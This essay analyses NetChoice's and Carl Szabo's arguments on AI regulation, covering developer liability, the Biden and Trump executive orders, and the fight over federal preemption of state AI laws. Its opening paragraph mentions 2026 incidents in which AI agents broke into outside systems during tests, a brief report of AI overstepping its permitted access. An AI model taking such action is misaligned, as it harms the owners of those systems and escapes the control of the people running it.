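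The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems during tests are a harder case for Szabo's reliance on existing law. The main federal hacking law punishes intentional access, and the people running a test may not have intended any. A company whose systems an agent entered could sue for negligence, but it would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and there are few accepted standards for containing such agents. A legal duty to isolate tests and report break-ins would supply a standard, but none of the laws Szabo listed does.

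NetChoice has since addressed the question of responsibility that Szabo left open. In July, NetChoice (2026) sent the FTC comments, signed by its policy director, Patrick Hedger, on a proposed policy about deceptive AI. The group repeated Szabo's point that the agency's existing powers already cover AI and asked it to distinguish the developer, which builds a model, from the deployer, which puts it to use.

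Hedger's example is a start-up that builds a customer service assistant on another company's model. The start-up writes the instructions, designs the screen and drafts the marketing, while the model's developer may never learn that the product exists. He therefore wants the start-up to be responsible for any disclosure to customers, and the developer to have to provide only technical documentation to the businesses that license its model. He argues that no company should be held responsible for a partner's decisions "outside its knowledge and beyond its control".

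That is fair when the start-up's own choices mislead the customer, but less fair when the fault lies in the model, which the start-up did not train and often cannot inspect. Hedger was writing about deception, but if courts divided liability for injuries the same way, a victim might only be able to sue a small company that could not pay. Ordinary product law often lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective part as well as the seller of the finished product. If AI developers faced the same liability as the makers of other tools, as Szabo proposed, they would sometimes have to pay for harm from products they had never seen.

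## Who should make the rules, and how the argument changed after 2023

Szabo objected to who was writing AI rules as well as to their content. In 2023 and 2024 he defended the powers of Congress against President Biden. Since Szabo left NetChoice, the group has mostly argued for federal control over the states, and it has welcomed President Trump's help in getting it.

### Szabo's changing case against the Biden order

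On October 30, 2023, Szabo called the Biden order an "AI red tape wishlist" and a "back-door regulatory scheme". In the NetChoice statement, he accused Biden of using concerns about AI "as an excuse to expand the President's power over the economy". He objected to the order's cost and motive but did not yet say that it was illegal.

By his interview with FITSNews, probably in early 2024, Szabo was warning that whoever controls AI can control speech, and he called the order "government overreach". FITSNews linked his remark to the administration's efforts against disinformation, but quoted nothing from him about how the order would restrict speech.

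The order's section on synthetic content (Federal Register, 2023) told the Commerce Department to report on ways of labelling and detecting such content and then to issue guidance. One topic was how to stop AI from producing sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent, which Szabo also wanted to prevent. This section is poor evidence that Biden was trying to dictate how a few popular chatbots behave, but Szabo's general worry is reasonable, because a government with that power would influence what millions of people read.

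Szabo made the constitutional argument on March 12, 2024, when he told the House subcommittee that Congress is the only branch allowed to create "such rules and regulations", and that the order violated the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, the executive branch needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic and political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied it to rule that the Environmental Protection Agency could not use a vague clause in an old law to make power companies shift away from coal.

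Szabo's first claim is too broad. Executive agencies routinely make binding rules under powers Congress has given them, and his own list of laws that already govern AI includes guidelines from the Food and Drug Administration. The major questions doctrine is a better argument, but anyone using it has to say which law the president relied on and why that law is not clear enough. Szabo named the doctrine in one sentence and never mentioned the law. Federal appeals courts also disagreed at the time about whether the doctrine applies to presidents.

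Nine days later, another witness made the missing argument to the same subcommittee. Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, explained that the reporting duties rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law meant to secure supplies for national defence. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the FTC who now works at the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology nonprofit, gave three reasons why the act could not support them:

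- The act helps the government obtain goods it needs, while Biden was using it to supervise an industry indefinitely.
- A general reference to the act cannot replace a decision by Congress, which was considering dozens of AI bills.
- The act is for emergencies, and there was no shortage of AI for the government to fix.

A brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, also concluded that parts of the order exceeded the president's powers under the act. The best defence of the order is that one section of the act lets the government collect information from industry, which is what Biden's reporting rule did. Chilson replied that the government normally uses this section to study whether industry can produce enough. No court settled the question before Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

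Unlike Szabo, Chilson also conceded that the president could issue the many parts of the order that only gathered information or told agencies how to use powers they already had. He said the order was on its strongest ground where it governed the government's own use of AI.

### Whether the order could shut down investment

Szabo warned in both October and March that officials could use the order to shut down any AI investment on a whim. The order's reporting requirement was much narrower. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

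According to Chilson, developers had to tell the government about their training plans, their security measures, who held the finished model, and how it performed in safety tests. He considered this an unlawful demand for sensitive business information. The reporting section did not, however, give officials the power to stop a model.

Other provisions could have led to stricter rules later. The order told officials to take steps towards making safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure such as power grids. Chilson counted eleven proposed regulations and thirty-two guidance documents among the order's 136 tasks. He warned that the FTC could treat voluntary guidance as evidence of what a careful company does, and that courts could do the same in injury cases. Investors had reason to worry about the resulting costs, but Szabo described a possible future risk as an immediate threat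 to every AI investment. Those costs would have come through later decisions that companies could challenge.

### From one president to fifty states

In March 2024 Szabo already wanted Congress to override, or "preempt", state privacy laws. He asked for a federal privacy law that "preempts the current patchwork of state laws". "Patchwork" is the industry's word for differing state rules that one company must obey at the same time. He criticised several state AI bills but did not ask for a federal law to preempt state AI laws.

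NetChoice opposed a much larger state bill that August, about three weeks before Szabo left. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as a biological weapons attack. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) is a letter from eight organisations, including NetChoice. It has no individual signatures, so it is unclear whether Szabo worked on it.

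The coalition mainly objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse", which is very close to Szabo's view. It also returned to the subject of Europe. An EU official had called the bill essential to aligning California's policy with Europe's, and the coalition replied that California should not follow "Europe's tech-skeptical lead". It said some of the bill's duties went beyond the EU AI Act, but did not say which.

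The coalition called the harms the bill aimed to prevent "entirely theoretical", partly because of research that found language models cannot acquire new skills on their own. This argument does not address one of the bill's central concerns, that a person might use a model to build a weapon. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

In 2025, NetChoice went further than the letter had, arguing that California should not regulate AI. In May of that year, its policy director, Patrick Hedger, applauded a House proposal to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, and NetChoice warned of a "massive patchwork" of more than 1,000 state bills. Seventeen Republican governors objected to the ban, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

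Later that year NetChoice instead asked Congress for a "temporary pause" that would still let states protect consumers and children from abuses of AI. By then it counted over 1,100 bills. That figure is a poor measure of the rules companies had to follow, because most state bills never pass. Only five states had enacted significant AI laws by that August.

NetChoice's headline estimate of the damage was a loss of 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030. The US Chamber of Commerce had produced the estimate by assuming that Colorado's AI law applied nationwide. It therefore measures the cost of one strict rule for everybody, which a federal law could also impose, rather than the cost of fifty different rules.

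The European evidence in the same statement has a similar problem. NetChoice cited a trade association's survey in which small technology firms in the EU and Britain lost an average of between $109,000 and $375,000 a year to regulatory delays. Those figures combine the EU with Britain, which has lighter AI rules, so they hide any difference between the two. Bradford's point about Europe's divided digital market better supports a single American standard.

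### Two Trump orders and the question of consistency

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an order against state AI rules. Hedger applauded it the same day in NetChoice's *President Trump Defends America From AI Red Tape Patchwork*, calling the federal government "the appropriate regulator". The association said there that the order "would preempt overly burdensome state rules".

A president cannot repeal a state law, however. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) criticised news outlets for reporting that Trump had blocked states from passing AI laws. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), uses less direct methods:

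- The Justice Department must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list lose access to some federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The FTC must explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.
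- Trump's advisers must draft a law for Congress that overrides conflicting state rules, though not those on child safety, data centres or states' own use of AI.

Szabo had told Congress that it was responsible for AI rules, "not the executive branch". NetChoice's support for Trump's order appears to contradict this. The best reply is that an order restraining regulation is different from an order imposing it. Biden's order made private companies file reports, while Trump's gave instructions to his own officials. If the Justice Department sues a state, a judge decides whether the state's law survives, and the order leaves the lasting solution to Congress.

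That reply works well for the task force and the draft law, since any president can send lawyers to court or ask Congress for a bill. It works less well for the broadband money, because Congress created the programme and a president has limited power to attach new conditions to it. It fails for the reporting standard, because if the commission adopted one, an agency would be imposing reporting duties on AI developers at a president's request and without a new law, much as Biden's order did. Szabo's major questions argument would apply equally, yet NetChoice singled out the plan for "transparency rules" in its announcement without objecting.

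NetChoice moved back towards Szabo's position in July 2026, when it told the FTC that only "actual law", not agency guidance, can override the states. Szabo has taken no known position on the Trump order, so any inconsistency is NetChoice's.

A second Trump order, issued on June 2, 2026, made the association more nervous. It set up a voluntary partnership to find and fix software vulnerabilities. The order encourages but does not require developers to give the government early access to their models, and it rules out a mandatory licence, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order.

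Hedger expected Trump to use the order lightly but feared what later presidents would do with it. NetChoice was concerned that the arrangement "will not remain voluntary" unless Congress acted or added safeguards. This is close to Szabo's 2023 warning about a back door to wider presidential control. The concern is fair, but it applies equally to the December order, which NetChoice applauded without mentioning that risk. A future president who wanted strict AI rules could sue states with weak ones or withhold money from them.

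### Europe returns in other debates

In 2026 NetChoice cited Europe more often in arguing against bills on competition and online speech than Szabo had ever done in arguing against AI rules. On February 4, its director of government affairs, Zachary Lilly, warned the House Judiciary Committee about "European copycat legislative models". In its statement, NetChoice (2026) linked two antitrust bills, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act and the App Store Freedom Act, to the EU's Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms treat their competitors.

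Lilly also listed the Kids Online Safety Act and proposals to repeal Section 230, but here the comparison with Europe is much looser. He traced the antitrust bills to a particular European law, but connected the speech bills to Europe only through a shared belief that governments should protect people from harmful ideas. American legislators have plenty of domestic reasons to worry about children online, and even if a bill is unconstitutional, that doesn't show that it follows a European model.

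AI came into this argument as a reason to leave large companies alone. NetChoice's *Importing Failure*, an undated post, says the first antitrust bill would burden Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta while they compete with China in AI. Its clearest example is Amazon's attempt to buy iRobot, the maker of robot vacuum cleaners. Amazon abandoned the purchase in January 2024, before the European Commission had made a final decision, but the post says European regulators blocked it. The post also says iRobot later came under Chinese ownership. The Commission reviewed the deal under its ordinary merger powers, so the case shows little about the Digital Markets Act or an American copy of it.

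Szabo's 2023 comparison was about AI, but by 2026 NetChoice was using Europe as a general label for regulation it disliked, which makes the comparison harder to test.

### The case for state laws

Data scientist Nathan Sanders and security expert Bruce Schneier published *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) on the day Trump signed the December order. They argued that states can act quickly, respond to local concerns and try different rules, while Congress had done almost nothing. They were especially worried about the power of a few very rich AI companies, and saw the states as the only effective check on it.

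They said the complaint about a patchwork "rings hollow" because makers of cars, toys, food and drugs also cope with local rules. That comparison is weaker than it looks because those industries combine state rules with national ones, and AI had few national rules. Federal car safety standards override different state standards on the same subject, and drug companies need one federal approval rather than approval from each state.

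Sanders and Schneier's better point is that AI companies already comply with the EU's rules, which are stricter than any American state's. They treat this as proof that compliance is possible, while NetChoice treats Europe as a warning. The companies' compliance is good evidence about what Google or OpenAI can manage, but not about what a start-up with ten employees can.

In March 2026 Hedger made the small-business argument against Connecticut's SB 5, a bill covering AI companions, automated hiring and the largest models. In testimony from NetChoice (2026), he repeated Szabo's claim that existing law was enough and supported it with a memorandum from Connecticut's attorney general. He added two arguments that Szabo had not made about state AI laws: that the bill would worsen the patchwork, and that Connecticut should wait because Trump's order had made a national framework likely.

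Hedger said many state duties "directly conflict", but he gave no example of two that a company could not both obey. Judging by the main laws on the largest models, the differences seem manageable. The table draws on *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

| State law | In force | Some of its duties |
|---|---|---|
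| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report most critical incidents within 15 days, and the most urgent within 24 hours; protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other two, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

A developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours will meet New York's deadline and California's usual one. California allows only 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, but a company can obey both states by following whichever deadline is shorter. The New York duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they hardly affect small firms. NetChoice's stronger objection is that a national company ends up following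 the strictest state, so legislators in Albany can set policy for Texans who never voted for them. The patchwork argument is also more convincing for laws on hiring or chatbots, which can apply to businesses of any size.

### Where the dispute stands

No federal statute overrides these state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), published on November 29, describes a year of attempts to override them through an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed FTC statement. Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, has argued throughout that the administration lacks the power to do so by these means. States have kept legislating, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June.

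The pressure may still have had some effect. Elon Musk's company xAI, a NetChoice member, sued Colorado over its AI law, and the Justice Department joined in. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a milder one based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important testing and safety requirements. But the legislature had its own doubts about the original law, so the effect of the litigation is hard to judge.

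Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Hedger welcomed the single national standard and the focus on punishing people who abuse AI, but NetChoice objected to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its requirements that developers share data.

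The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, protect minors and regulate the businesses that use AI. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

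Democrats take control of the House in January, and Trahan now wants the federal law to set only a minimum, so states could keep any rule that is more protective. This could be worse for NetChoice than no federal law, because its members would face new national duties and still have to obey the strictest states' laws.
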